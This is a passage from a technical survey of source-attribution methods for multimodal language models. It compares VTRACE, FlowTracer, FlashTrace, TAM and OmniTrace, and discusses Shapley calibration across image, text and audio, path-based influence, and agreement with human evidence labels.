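VTRACE produces a single ranking. It first applies the centring described above. If fᵢ is the vector that token i contributes through an attention head, and M is the set of input tokens in the same modality, the centred vector is

f̃ᵢ = fᵢ − (1/|M|) Σᵣ fᵣ

where r runs over the tokens in M. VTRACE uses the centred vectors to calculate a raw score uᵢ for each token, counting both direct and indirect influence.

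Centring doesn't ensure that the total scores of two modalities are in the right proportion. VTRACE therefore measures how much the response depends on each modality. It replaces all the image tokens with padding, then all the text tokens in the prompt, then both, and records the fall in the response's log-probability each time. With D_I, D_T and D_IT for these three drops, the Shapley values of the image and the text are

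φ_I = ½ (D_I + D_IT − D_T)

φ_T = ½ (D_T + D_IT − D_I)

Suppose hiding the image lowers the output score by 0.6, hiding the text lowers it by 1.0, and hiding both lowers it by 1.4. The image's Shapley value is ½ (0.6 + 1.4 − 1.0) = 0.5, and the text's is ½ (1.0 + 1.4 − 0.6) = 0.9. The separate drops add up to 1.6, which is 0.2 more than the joint drop, and the Shapley values split this overlap equally.

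VTRACE then multiplies every image score by a common factor λ:

λ = (φ_I / φ_T) · (total raw text score / total raw image score)

If the raw scores add up to 2 for the image and 18 for the text, λ is (0.5/0.9) · (18/2) = 5. Multiplying the image scores by 5 raises their total to 10, and 10 to 18 is the same ratio as 0.5 to 0.9. The ranking among the patches and among the words doesn't change.

#### How much calibration helps

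Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on six benchmarks of visual reasoning. When they ranked image and text tokens together, VTRACE's average area under the insertion curve was 7.1 percent higher than that of the best earlier methods, and its area under the deletion curve was 18.0 percent lower. VTRACE also did better on wrong answers, with an insertion area of 0.640 compared with 0.605 for the best earlier method. But on one benchmark with the small model InternVL3.5-2B, an earlier method had a slightly higher insertion area (0.714 compared with 0.707).

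Most of this improvement doesn't come from calibration:

| Version of VTRACE | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without calibration | 0.602 | 0.200 |
| Without centring | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.470 | 0.273 |

*Effect of removing each step when image and text tokens are ranked together, from Yuan and colleagues.*

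Calibration raises the insertion area by only 0.008 and lowers the deletion area by 0.013. Counting indirect paths makes a much larger difference.

The small gain may partly reflect how the test works. It removes or restores tokens in up to 20 groups of about equal size. For an input of 250 tokens, each group has 12 or 13, so the top ten all fall within the first group. Replacing seven text tokens in the top ten with seven patches could completely change what a user sees but affect only a small part of the curve.

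Calibration also changes the ranking less than the factor of 5 might suggest. Suppose the image in the example has 300 tokens and the text has 60. After calibration, the average score is 10/300, or 0.033, for an image patch and 18/60, or 0.30, for a text token. A patch still needs nine times the average patch's score to match the average text token. This gap is reasonable if the image's effect is spread evenly over its patches, because removing any one of them would then have little effect on the output.

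#### Weak points of the factor

The factor depends on how the experimenter hides a modality. Yuan and colleagues replace each hidden position with the same padding vector. As described earlier, a long run of identical vectors can itself damage the response. Suppose this damage added 0.3 to both the image's drop and the joint drop in the example. Without it, the image's Shapley value would be 0.2 instead of 0.5, and λ would be 2 instead of 5.

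A drop can also be negative, if the response becomes more probable without the image. VTRACE skips calibration and keeps the raw scores when either modality's Shapley value is zero or negative, so scores can jump when a value falls to zero. If the raw totals are 2 for the image and 18 for the text, and the text's Shapley value is 1, an image value of 0.01 would reduce the image's total to 0.18. If the image value fell to −0.01, its total would return to 2, about eleven times as high, even though the image had become slightly less useful.

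VTRACE measures the drops on the whole response, but different sentences can rely on different sources. In the pump answer, sentence 2 may depend mainly on the recording and sentence 3 on the manual, so a shared factor could be wrong for both. A user could calculate separate factors for each sentence without running the model again, because the same runs provide the probability of every token.

A multiplicative factor also can't correct scores that are too low in one range and too high in another. In the first version of OmniTrace, Yan and colleagues compared the image's predicted share of a sentence's sources with its share in labels from other AI models. Predicted shares between 0.3 and 0.6 were slightly too low, while those above 0.7 tended to be too high.

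Yuan and colleagues tested only images and text, but the calculation can also include sound. Three modalities give seven combinations to hide, so exact Shapley values take seven extra runs, compared with 81 for leave-one-out in the pump example.

Hiding inputs in combination is especially useful for video with sound because the two streams often contain the same evidence. Suppose that for sentence 2, hiding either the soundtrack or the picture alone causes a drop of 0.1, but hiding both causes a drop of 0.8 because either the rattle or the trembling needle is enough. Hiding the manual causes a separate drop of 0.4. Using the single drops as weights would give the manual two thirds of the credit. The Shapley values are 0.4 for each of the three inputs, so the manual would get one third.

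Standardising is a simpler alternative that needs no extra runs. It subtracts each modality's mean score and divides by that modality's standard deviation. Yan and colleagues did this for their embedding baseline on documents, because text and image similarities were on different scales. But this gives both modalities the same mean and spread even if one of them had no effect on the model's output.

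### Captions and transcripts

Another way to get a common scale is to turn everything into text. Images become captions and speech becomes transcripts, so a text-only attribution method can rank all the sources. The sources also become easy to read and delete.

*MultAttnAttrib* compares using images with using captions in tests where models had to find the sources of answers about long documents. Captions improved the GPT baselines, mainly by raising precision. They helped the Qwen baselines slightly when the sources were text, but made results worse when the sources were images or a mix of text and images. The paper attributes this to Qwen relying more on fine visual detail and being less able to reason from descriptions.

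These tests measure whether a model can find the right source, not which source it used when it wrote its answer. If Qwen2.5-Omni answered from the pixels, an attribution based on captions would describe how a model responds to a different input. A caption such as "a technician works on a pump" would leave out the trembling needle, and a speech transcript would leave out the rattle, so an attribution based on them could credit sentence 2 entirely to the manual.

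A more detailed caption would help, but its writer has to know in advance which details will matter. A caption written after seeing the answer might mention the needle only because the answer mentions a fault. The caption would then look like a better source than the original image was.

Translation doesn't remove the problem of scale either. A 20-word caption has fewer tokens than a 200-word one, so the length of the caption can change an image's score and how it compares with a passage of text.

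One could check how much of an image's effect a caption preserves by replacing the image with the caption and recomputing the log-probability of the original response. Suppose the log-probability falls by 0.6 nats per token when the image is hidden and by 0.5 when the caption replaces it. The caption then preserves only a sixth of the image's effect, so it would be a poor substitute for the image in attribution. If the drop with the caption were close to zero, ranking the caption's words would be more defensible, although the model might still process them differently from the image.

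Captions and transcripts are more suitable when they are the only input the model receives. A system that transcribes a meeting and passes the transcript to a text model can attribute a summary to the transcript, because that is what the model received. The attribution still can't show whether the transcription was wrong or left out something important.

### How much do models rely on each modality?

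If a model relies mainly on text, a fair ranking will contain mostly text, so it helps to measure each modality's share before deciding that a ranking is unbalanced.

*MM-SHAP* (2022) introduced such a measure for models that take images and text. It calculates a Shapley value φᵢ for each input token and adds up the absolute values:

text share = Σ |φᵢ| over text tokens / Σ |φᵢ| over all tokens

One measure divides a model's reliance on its input between text and image. It doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so it also works on a model that fails at the task. The text share of one model, ALBEF, was 62.4 percent after fine-tuning to answer questions about images and 56.0 percent after fine-tuning to find objects from descriptions. Since fine-tuning can change how much a model relies on each modality, a calibration factor from one version of a model might not suit another.

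The share in *MM-SHAP* differs from the one in VTRACE, which treats each modality as a single source. Suppose one patch raises the log-probability of an answer by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3. Together they add 0.6 to the image's total in *MM-SHAP*, but their effects would cancel when VTRACE hides the whole image. The *MM-SHAP* share is better for finding how much the image influences the output, while the VTRACE share is better for finding how much the image supports the output overall.

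In *Dr. SHAP-AV*, Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) applied the first kind of measure to speech recognition from sound and lip movements. They studied six models and estimated the Shapley values by sampling 2,000 combinations of visible tokens. Video's share of the total rose as noise increased, but audio still accounted for 38 to 46 percent at −10 decibels, where the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

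Cappellazzo and colleagues interpret this as a persistent bias toward audio, since they would expect the video to dominate much more. The absolute values make this harder to judge, because noisy audio could get a large share by pushing the models' predictions up and down without helping them. The result therefore shows that audio still influenced the output, but not that it still helped the models.

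In a simpler test with clean speech, removing the video hardly changed the error rate, while removing the audio raised it by a factor of ten to a hundred for most models. The four models trained only on sound and video together failed almost completely without sound, but two models also trained to read lips without sound did better.

The balance can also change within one response. In two of the models, Whisper-Flamingo and Omni-AVSR, the audio share grew as the transcript progressed, while in AV-HuBERT it stayed stable. This is another reason to calibrate each sentence separately. The exact shares probably don't carry over to questions about ordinary videos, because lip movements and speech contain much of the same information, while a video's images and soundtrack often contain different information.

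### Sound and picture in one recording

The first version of OmniTrace included a direct comparison of sound and picture. Yan and colleagues used 102 questions about videos that lasted an average of 32 seconds. They selected sources from the frames and the soundtrack separately and combined the two sets. On Qwen2.5-Omni, agreement with labels from other AI models was highest when they used both:

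| Sources used | F1 over one-second bins |
|---|---|
| Frames and sound | 35.80 |
| Frames only | 29.61 |
| Sound only | 21.33 |

*Video attribution in the first version of OmniTrace.*

With MiniCPM-o 4.5, using only the frames was slightly worse than using both frames and sound, and using only the sound was about as good as using only the frames.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the two streams provide complementary evidence. This is plausible, but combining two sets also increases the number of selected seconds. If each set contains different correct seconds, recall rises, and F1 can rise with it even if the method cannot determine which stream mattered more. Selecting the same total number of seconds in all three conditions would separate the two explanations.

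The value of 35.80 also differs from the paper's main result for the same model and task, which is 40.16. The comparison probably used different settings, so it is best to rely only on the differences between its three conditions.

More importantly, the test combines the streams without ranking them. If the method selected second 23 because of the needle and the labels marked it because of the rattle, the test would still count the result as correct. This is enough for many users, since they can play that second and check both the needle and the rattle. But it doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether the model would still detect the fault if the gauge were out of view.

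The current version of OmniTrace tests videos without their soundtracks and uses separate recordings for audio. This makes each test cleaner, but it leaves open whether attention can be used to compare the two streams of one recording. To test this on the pump video, an experimenter could replay sentence 2 with the soundtrack silenced, with the frames blacked out, and with both changes at once, and check whether the attention mass on each stream matches its Shapley value.

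## How is evidence followed through intermediate tokens?

A score on an audio position may not measure the influence of the sound, even when sound and picture are scored on a fair scale, because evidence can move away from the position where it entered. This happens in two ways.

Evidence can move between tokens through the decoder's layers. When position t attends to position i, part of the vector from i is added to the vector at t, and later layers use the updated vector. After a few layers, an audio position may hold visual information, and the last word of the question may hold some information from every modality.

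Evidence can also reach later words through the answer itself. Once the model has written "rattle", later words can draw on that word without using the soundtrack directly. The embedding of "rattle" is the same whether the model detected the noise, inferred it from the needle or guessed. A method that scores only direct contributions could therefore give the soundtrack almost no credit for sentence 3, even if the model would not have advised stopping the pump without it.

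### Adding up all the paths

VTRACE, the method of Yuan and colleagues, first estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later one. For a source i and a receiver j, this is

W(i, j) = mean over layers of [ Σₕ Aⱼ(i) · ⟨f̃ᵢ, Δⱼ⟩ ]⁺ / ‖Δⱼ‖

Here Δⱼ is the total update that a layer's attention heads add at position j, and f̃ᵢ is the centred vector from the previous section. The score is high if j attends to i and the vector from i points in the same direction as the whole update. Negative contributions count as zero.

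A path from i through r to j gets the product W(i, r) · W(r, j). Adding these products over every possible r gives the entry for i and j in W², and W³ does the same for paths of three steps. VTRACE divides W by its largest entry to get Ŵ, and adds up all the powers:

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

The number γ sets how much weight longer paths get. Every step leads to a later token, so no path among T tokens has more than T − 1 steps and the series ends. Multiplying I + R by I − γŴ cancels every term except I, which gives the closed form on the right. The software can therefore compute one matrix inverse instead of searching for paths. It can also reuse the matrix for other targets. Explaining every generated token instead of one span raised the median runtime only from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds.

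In an example with γ = 1, a model receives two image patches, A and D, and generates a word B and then the answer C. A contributes 1.0 to B, and B contributes 0.5 to C. A and D also contribute 0.1 and 0.3 directly to C, so D ranks above A by direct contribution alone. But A contributes another 1.0 · 0.5 = 0.5 through B, which brings its total to 0.6 and ranks it above D.

Following only the strongest path would have been enough here, but not when the evidence is spread over many weak paths. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a police officer's cap affected the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct score, 51st by its strongest path and 2nd by all paths together.

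Their averages show the same shift. Counting only direct contributions, 58 percent of a generated token's credit went to the 20 tokens just before it. Counting all paths, 75 percent went to tokens further back, mostly in the question, the image and the early reasoning. The image's share of the credit for an answer rose from 0.7 percent with direct contributions alone to 1.6 percent with paths of up to two steps, 6.2 percent with up to eight, and 8.5 percent with all paths.

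The removal tests are better evidence of accuracy than the image's larger share, because a larger share isn't necessarily more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues left out indirect paths, the area under the insertion curve fell from 0.610 to 0.470 in the joint ranking. It also fell, from 0.631 to 0.578, when they ranked patches only against other patches. The image's total share doesn't affect that second ranking, so the indirect paths also help to find the right part of the image.

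#### What the sum depends on

Dividing by the largest entry can let an unrelated pair of tokens change the ranking. In the four-token case the largest entry is 1.0, so the division changes nothing. If the same sequence also contains an unrelated pair with a contribution of 4.0, all the other entries shrink to a quarter of their value, and a two-step path shrinks to a sixteenth. A's total becomes 0.025 + 0.031 = 0.056 and D's becomes 0.075, so D is ahead again, although the original contributions among the four tokens have not changed.

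Adjusting γ can offset this, but the best value depends on the matrix. VTRACE did best with γ = 1. When Yuan and colleagues applied the same sum to the contributions from IFR, the best overall value was about 0.5.

Long inputs create a second difficulty, because the number of paths grows very quickly. If every token contributed 0.01 to every later one, a token with n others between it and the answer would get a total of 0.01 · 1.01ⁿ. That total is 0.07 when n is 200 and 0.54 when n is 400, so the earlier token would score seven times as high just because of its position. Real contributions are uneven, and attention weights must sum to one, which limits the effect. Still, the pump example has about 13,000 tokens, and nobody has shown that the sum works on a video of that length.

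The final score also gives credit to relays. VTRACE doesn't rank input tokens by R alone. It multiplies what a token passes on to the target by one plus what the token received:

uᵣ = (1 + received by r) · (passed from r to the target)

Suppose a patch contributes 0.4 to a word in the question, and that word contributes 0.5 to the answer. The patch gets 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.2 for this path. The word gets (1 + 0.4) · 0.5 = 0.7, of which 0.2 is the patch's evidence counted a second time. The calibration between modalities can correct the totals for image and text, but the word still ranks higher among the other words because it gets credit for content it only passed on. A question word may therefore score high because the model collected visual evidence there.

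### FlashTrace and FlowTracer

Two other methods from 2026, both designed for models that reason in text, also follow influence through generated tokens. FlashTrace works backward from the answer. It finds the reasoning tokens that contributed most, makes them the new targets, weighted by importance, and repeats this for a limited number of steps. In the four-token case, one step back through B would find A. Evidence that passed through a longer chain of tokens than the limit allows would get too little credit.

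Yuan and colleagues' FlowTracer treats attention as flow through a network. It averages the attention heads over a chosen range of layers, gives each link a capacity, favours links that lead toward the answer, and requires the flow out of each position to equal the flow in. If ten later words draw on "rattle", FlowTracer divides what "rattle" received among them, whereas VTRACE can pass on credit for all of it through each one. Dividing the credit keeps totals from growing with the number of paths. But reading a word doesn't use it up, so there is no obvious reason for influence to be conserved in this way.

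| Method | Indirect influence | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | not counted | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| FlowTracer | conserved flow | 0.526 | 0.253 |
| FlashTrace | a limited number of steps | 0.573 | 0.224 |
| VTRACE | all paths | 0.614 | 0.182 |

*Image and text tokens ranked together on Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over the six benchmarks of Yuan and colleagues.*

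FlowTracer follows long routes through intermediate tokens but still does slightly worse than IFR, which measures only direct contributions. A likely reason is that FlowTracer starts from attention weights alone and ignores the vectors they multiply. How well a method measures each step seems to matter as much as how many steps it follows.

In its own ablation, VTRACE scored 0.470 without indirect paths, well below IFR, so its direct scores are weak by themselves. Adding the paths raised the score to 0.610, but part of that gain may only compensate for the weak direct scores. VTRACE's improvement over FlashTrace, from 0.573 to 0.614, is probably closer to what a user would notice, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

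### Is a path in the matrix a causal path?

A product of two contributions doesn't establish that anything travelled from the first token to the last, partly because W averages over layers. Suppose A contributes to B only in layer 20, and B contributes to C only in layer 5. W contains both steps, so their product is nonzero, even though B contributed to C before receiving anything from A.

Multiplying the attention weights that link token A to B and B to C doesn't show which information C uses from B. For example, B might take the colour of an object from A and its grammatical role from the words before it. If C uses only the grammar, none of A's evidence reaches C, but the product is the same as if C had used the colour. The product also leaves out the feed-forward blocks between the attention blocks, which can transform or discard what a token has received.

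In their removal tests, Yuan and colleagues changed only the image and the prompt, and kept the generated words fixed. These tests can show that the cap influenced the response as a whole, including the words "wearing" and "badge", but not that it influenced the final answer through "badge". Testing that would require interfering with "badge" itself, for instance by blocking the answer's attention to it, and checking whether removing the cap then has less effect on the answer.

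A related weakness, reported in the VTRACE paper, is that the method can miss important regions that the written reasoning doesn't clearly mention. In the paper's example, it marked the relevant balls on a table, but also a player and the table's edge.

#### Blocking the routes

Gupta and colleagues blocked routes from the image to the answer in a task where a model named a fruit in a photograph. In one condition, they blocked attention from the current position to the image when the model named the fruit. Other positions after the image could still attend to it and pass on information. In the second condition, they also blocked those positions from attending to the image.

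| Model | No blocking | Direct route blocked | All routes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 65.1 | 6.4 | 31.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.9 | 33.4 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.8 | 36.1 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3 | 46.7 | 28.5 |

*Percentage of fruits named correctly, from Gupta and colleagues.*

In both 7-billion-parameter models, blocking the indirect routes as well as the direct one reduced performance by another 18 points. This is much better evidence for relays than a matrix product provides, because the answers got worse when the relays were removed. A score that covers only the direct route would underestimate the image's influence in these models.

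In the smaller models, the extra blocking made no clear difference or even helped. With only the direct route blocked, the 0.5-billion-parameter model more often said there was no fruit, or named something from the accompanying maths puzzle, such as money. With everything blocked, models still got some answers right by guessing common fruits. The percentages therefore don't measure how much information travelled by each route, and the smaller models may have relays that this test can't detect.

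They also blocked attention to all previously generated words. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision then gave an answer about the fruit in only 25.9 percent of cases, down from 93.8, and tended to repeat phrases like "the fruit the fruit". This shows that the model needs its earlier words to write fluently, but it is little evidence of whether those words carried evidence from the image.

#### Rewriting a sentence

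The replay test keeps the words fixed, so it misses evidence that passes through them. To test this route, an experimenter can silence the sound, let the model write a new sentence 2, and then score the original sentence 3 after each version of sentence 2.

Suppose silencing the soundtrack while keeping sentence 2 lowers the log-probability of sentence 3 by 0.05 nats per token. Inserting the new sentence 2, say "The pump kept running normally", while leaving the soundtrack intact lowers it by 0.60, and doing both lowers it by 0.90. The rattle then has a total effect of 0.90 on sentence 3, almost all of it through sentence 2. Changing sentence 2 alone has a smaller effect because the model can still detect the rattle in the soundtrack when the text doesn't mention it.

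This takes one new generation and three extra scoring runs for each source and sentence, so it is too slow for all 81 units. It would be a reasonable check on a few units that VTRACE ranks highly but the replay test doesn't.

### When earlier words blur an image map

Some researchers treat the influence of earlier words as a nuisance to remove. In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) start with a simple image map for a generated word, made by multiplying the decoder's vector at each image position by the vocabulary weights for that word. The map has high values wherever the vector would predict the word. When a caption mentions a plate and then a fork, the map for "fork" also highlights the plate. Across random pairs of words, more closely related words had more similar maps.

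Their method, Token Activation Map (TAM), estimates this interference and subtracts it:

refined map = [ filter( map − s · context map ) ]⁺

The context map is a weighted average of the maps for the prompt and the earlier generated words, with more weight on words more relevant to the current one. Repeats of the current word get no weight, since subtracting their maps would erase the object itself. The factor s scales the context map to fit the current map as closely as possible, and the filter removes isolated bright spots.

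Suppose the map for "fork" is 0.8 on the plate and 0.6 on the fork, while the context map is 0.9 on the plate and 0.2 on the fork. The best-fitting s is 0.99. Subtracting s times the context map leaves −0.09 on the plate, which is set to zero, and 0.40 on the fork.

In *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose two changes, together called ERCR. First, they compute each map on the image at three sizes and average the results. Resizing shifts the borders between image tokens, so an object split awkwardly across several tokens at one size may fit better at another. Second, they reverse TAM's weighting, giving more weight to earlier words that are less related to the current one. They argue that maps of related words may contain evidence the current word shares, which shouldn't be subtracted.

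Both groups score the maps by measuring how well the map for an object word overlaps the object's outline, and how much of the image stays blank for words like "the" and "is". The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Version | Object words | Function words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 24.8 | 43.3 | 31.6 |
| Subtract a plain average of earlier maps | 27.8 | 49.9 | 35.7 |
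| Subtract with TAM's weights | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |
| Subtract with ERCR's weights | 27.1 | 91.4 | 41.8 |
| Complete ERCR, with three image sizes | 29.4 | 91.6 | 44.5 |

*Image maps for captions by Qwen2-VL-2B, from Liang and colleagues.*

On object words, a plain average did at least as well as either weighting. The more elaborate weights mostly keep the maps for function words blank, which is useful for display but doesn't help a user locate the evidence for "fork". These results also leave open whether related or unrelated words cause the interference. Using three image sizes, however, raised the score on object words from 27.1 to 29.4.

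Subtraction can also remove real evidence. Liang and colleagues found that ERCR's subtraction removed 83 percent of the map outside the object's outline and 58 percent of the map inside it.

Overlap with an object's outline doesn't show what the model used. Li and colleagues avoided removal tests because changing the image changes the generated text, which makes the outputs hard to compare. Liang and colleagues solved this by holding the text fixed and rescoring the same word. When they removed the 10 percent of the image ranked highest by each map, the log-probability of object words fell by 0.87 with an unrefined map, 0.94 with TAM and 1.21 with ERCR. TAM's subtraction hardly changed faithfulness on this model, but it made a large difference on others, such as InternVL2.5-8B, where the falls were 0.12, 1.07 and 1.24.

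Because the text is fixed, the word "plate" stays in the caption when the picture of the plate disappears. If the model wrote "fork" partly because it had just written "plate", the pictured plate influenced "fork" through that word, and this test leaves that influence out. VTRACE would add it to the plate's score, while TAM is designed to subtract it. Subtracting it makes sense for finding the fork in the picture, but it omits part of what the word "fork" depended on.

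### Sound at picture positions

Sound and picture can also mix before the model writes anything. Jung and colleagues measured this mixing in the experiments introduced in the first section. They used ten-second clips and asked the model to choose among 20 descriptions. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, they found 349 clips in which the sound determined the answer and 548 in which the picture did. They then blanked the decisive modality, restored internal states at the other modality's positions, and measured how far the probability of the original answer recovered.

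| Positions restored | Sound decisive, picture positions restored | Picture decisive, audio positions restored |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.6 (1,440 tokens) | 8.2 (249 tokens) |
| Random | 4.2 (603) | 4.6 (144) |
| On the object or during its sound | 5.0 (613) | 5.0 (149) |
| Sink tokens | 6.2 (603) | 5.5 (144) |
| Cross-modal sinks | 5.6 (301) | 3.0 (72) |
| Other sinks | 0.7 (301) | 1.9 (72) |

*Recovery in percentage points on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, from Jung and colleagues.*

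Cross-modal sinks are the half of the sink tokens that receive relatively more attention from the other modality. At image positions, they make up about a fifth of the tokens but produce 58 percent of the recovery. The other sinks produce 7 percent, less than expected from random tokens.

The broader claim that sinks in general hold this information has weaker support. The definition of a sink is loose enough to include 603 of the 1,440 picture tokens. In a separate check, sink and object tokens made up 71 percent of the most influential 5 percent of picture positions. But they would make up about 67 percent of all picture positions if the two groups overlapped only by chance.

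It is also unclear why cross-modal sinks hold the information they do. Attention moves information from the attended token to the token attending to it. Audio tokens that attend strongly to a picture token therefore receive visual content, without adding any audio information to the picture token. Position in the sequence may partly explain what these sinks hold. A picture token near the end of a clip can draw on many earlier audio tokens, and few later picture tokens can attend to it, so it would count as cross-modal.

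When the sound was decisive, restoring the audio positions raised the answer's probability by 63.7 points, compared with 9.6 for the picture positions. Most of the usable information about the sound had therefore stayed in the audio positions. The other models varied a lot. Restoring picture positions recovered 35.6 points in video-SALMONN-o1 but only 1.9 in the 3-billion-parameter version of video-SALMONN2+. In that version, restoring audio positions recovered nothing, perhaps because it has only 60 audio tokens per clip.

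Changing attention to these tokens also changes the output. Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes describes an object that isn't there, such as a barking dog when the clip shows a braying zebra. Jung and colleagues increased attention to the cross-modal sinks and reduced attention to the others while the model described 360 animal clips. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 48 to 37 percent. Increasing attention to all audio and video tokens raised the share to 51 percent, so the choice of tokens mattered. The captions became slightly less complete, with the F1 for mentioned objects falling from 55.2 to 52.4.

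For the pump video, the order of the tokens limits which scores are in doubt. Picture tokens come first within each two-second chunk, so those for seconds 22 and 23 can't contain information about the rattle, but those from second 24 onward can. If the picture at second 30 scores highly for sentence 2, an experimenter can silence the soundtrack before it reaches the encoder, replay the same answer and compute the score again. If the score stays high, it probably reflects what the picture shows, most likely the trembling needle. If it drops sharply, the picture tokens were probably carrying information from the sound.

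## Do attributions match what people mark and what the model cites?

A person checking the pump answer would look for the evidence for each sentence: the hand on the valve from second 12 to 15, the rattle from second 22, and the passage in the manual. Researchers collect such judgements as reference labels and measure how closely an attribution matches them. This comparison needs no extra runs of the model.

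### Where the labels come from

For video, the October 2026 version of OmniTrace uses NExT-GQA, a set of questions about videos for which people marked the time spans containing the evidence. For documents, it uses MMDocRAG, where each question comes with candidate passages and images. The candidates that contain the evidence are called gold quotes, and the others are distractors.

Both sets tie the labels to a question, because the labels existed before any model wrote a response. In the pump example, annotators might mark only the rattle as evidence for what went wrong. An attribution that links sentence 1 to seconds 12 to 15 would then count as an error, although it is right for that sentence. If the model answers wrongly, the marks still point to the evidence for the right answer.

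For the first version of OmniTrace, Yan and colleagues had two other AI models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, write labels for each generated sentence. The models were given the sources and the response, and listed the passages, images or time spans that supported each sentence. Yan and colleagues told them to include a source only if the sentence needed it, to keep time spans short, and to leave the list empty if nothing supported the sentence.

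Four people then labelled 26.6 percent of the data, using Qwen2.5-Omni's responses, and their agreement with the AI labels was 88.17 percent. Agreement was highest for images in summaries, with an F1 of 94.30, and lower for questions about video (85.28) and audio (81.75). The AI labels are therefore a reasonable substitute for human ones. But the labelling models had no information about how the response was generated, so their labels show which parts of the input support a sentence, which may not be the parts the model used to write it.

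### What the first version's scores measure

The table compares votes based on attention with self-citation.

| Sources | Qwen2.5-Omni, votes | Qwen2.5-Omni, self-citation | MiniCPM-o 4.5, votes | MiniCPM-o 4.5, self-citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in summaries | 75.66 | 9.25 | 30.57 | 9.06 |
| Images in summaries | 76.59 | 40.60 | 75.43 | 66.53 |
| Images in questions | 56.60 | 61.03 | 37.00 | 39.39 |
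| Audio summaries | 83.12 | 4.43 | 33.52 | 0.08 |
| Audio questions | 49.90 | 29.01 | 46.94 | 34.66 |
| Video questions | 40.16 | 13.67 | 22.85 | 18.26 |

*F1 against the AI labels in the first version of OmniTrace, with attention averaged over all layers.*

Yan and colleagues conclude that every variant of their method substantially outperforms the alternatives. But on questions about images, self-citation did better than these votes on both models. The variant that uses only the last layer beat self-citation on both models, scoring 65.44 and 45.41, and the gradient-based variant beat it on Qwen2.5-Omni, scoring 65.02.

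The largest gaps are also hard to interpret. In audio summaries, the votes went to segments that a speech recogniser had already marked out, while self-citation had to produce times from the raw recording. On text in summaries, self-citation scored below random selection, which scored 10.98 and 12.05. A model that can summarise a conversation should find the relevant passages more often than chance, so it probably confused the passage numbers or broke the required output format.

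A good match with the labels doesn't indicate a correct answer either. On questions about images and video, F1 was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, or slightly higher. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model may attend to relevant evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion.

As described earlier, the answer option with the most votes matched the model's choice in 93.84 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four options. But a model can attend to the text of the option it names regardless of why it chose that option.

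A program that ignored the model's internals and looked up the answer letter in the prompt would score 100 percent on this check. A more informative check would be to hide the image regions with the most votes and test whether the model still chose the same option.

### Good agreement on documents, little on video

In the current version, attention mass has an AUROC of 0.829 against the human marks on documents but only 0.637 on video. The highest-ranked second of video falls within the marked evidence in 23.0 percent of cases, barely more than the 21.5 percent for a second chosen at random.

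A ranking can have an AUROC above chance even if its top choice is nearly random, because AUROC counts all pairs of relevant and irrelevant items equally. Suppose 4 of a video's 20 seconds contain the evidence, and a ranking puts one irrelevant second at the top and the four relevant ones next. Its top choice is wrong, but it orders 60 of the 64 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.94.

Seconds that attract attention regardless of the question could cause this error repeatedly. In the first version, the sources selected for summaries lay on average 44 percent of the way through the input, slightly before the middle. Whether the same tendency explains the video result is unknown. Showing users several highly ranked stretches would be safer than showing a single second.

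### Why the more causal ranking agrees less

On documents, the quotes that leave-one-out finds affect the response slightly more than those that attention mass finds, but leave-one-out's AUROC is only 0.721. Yan and colleagues report this gap in agreement but don't test its cause.

Redundancy is one reason attributions can differ from what people mark. If two gold quotes contain the same fact, people may mark both, while leave-one-out gives each a score near zero. Knowledge from training has a similar effect. For example, the pump manual supports sentence 3 but may barely affect it.

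A quote can also affect the response without being good evidence. If a distractor misled the model, leave-one-out would correctly give it a high score, but that score would count as a mistake in the comparison with human marks.

Size might also explain some of the difference, because the gold quotes tend to be larger than the others and attention mass favours large quotes much more than leave-one-out does. Ranking the quotes by size alone uses no information about the model, so any AUROC above 0.5 from that ranking would show how much agreement size can produce by itself.

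#### Answers from unmarked frames

The same gap appears in the video agent that AlHamidi and colleagues audited by scrambling its retrieved frames. The test questions come from the LVBench benchmark, which annotates the intervals that contain the answers. The retrieved frames overlapped the annotated interval for only 520 of 1,249 questions. The agent gave 293 of its 568 correct answers after retrieving only frames outside the interval.

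| Retrieved frames | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap the annotated interval | 45.3 points (275 questions) | 19.1 points (245) |
| No overlap | 32.5 points (293) | 24.2 points (436) |

*How much more often the answer changed with scrambled frames than with intact ones, from AlHamidi and colleagues.*

Scrambling the frames changed the 293 answers 32.5 points more often than rerunning the agent on intact frames did. Therefore many of these answers depended on what the frames showed rather than on guesswork or general knowledge. A long video may show the same fact more than once, and AlHamidi and colleagues acknowledge that the annotated intervals may leave out some sufficient evidence.

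Finding the annotated interval still helped. The agent answered 53 percent of questions correctly when its frames overlapped the interval and 40 percent when they didn't.

The effect of scrambling frames poorly predicted whether they overlapped the marked interval, with an AUROC of 0.532 and a confidence interval (0.499 to 0.566) that includes chance. Among correct answers, overlapping frames had the larger effect, but mainly because the answers changed less often when the frames were intact. Among wrong answers, the relationship was reversed. So a strong effect doesn't prove that the agent found the evidence people marked, and an agent that missed that evidence may still have used its frames.

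### Asking the model to cite its sources

In tests for the current version of OmniTrace, Qwen2.5-Omni cited a valid source in 82 percent of its responses about documents, but in only 38 percent for audio and 31 percent for video. The model can cite a numbered quote by copying its number, but a recording has no visible numbers, so the model has to express a moment as a time in seconds.

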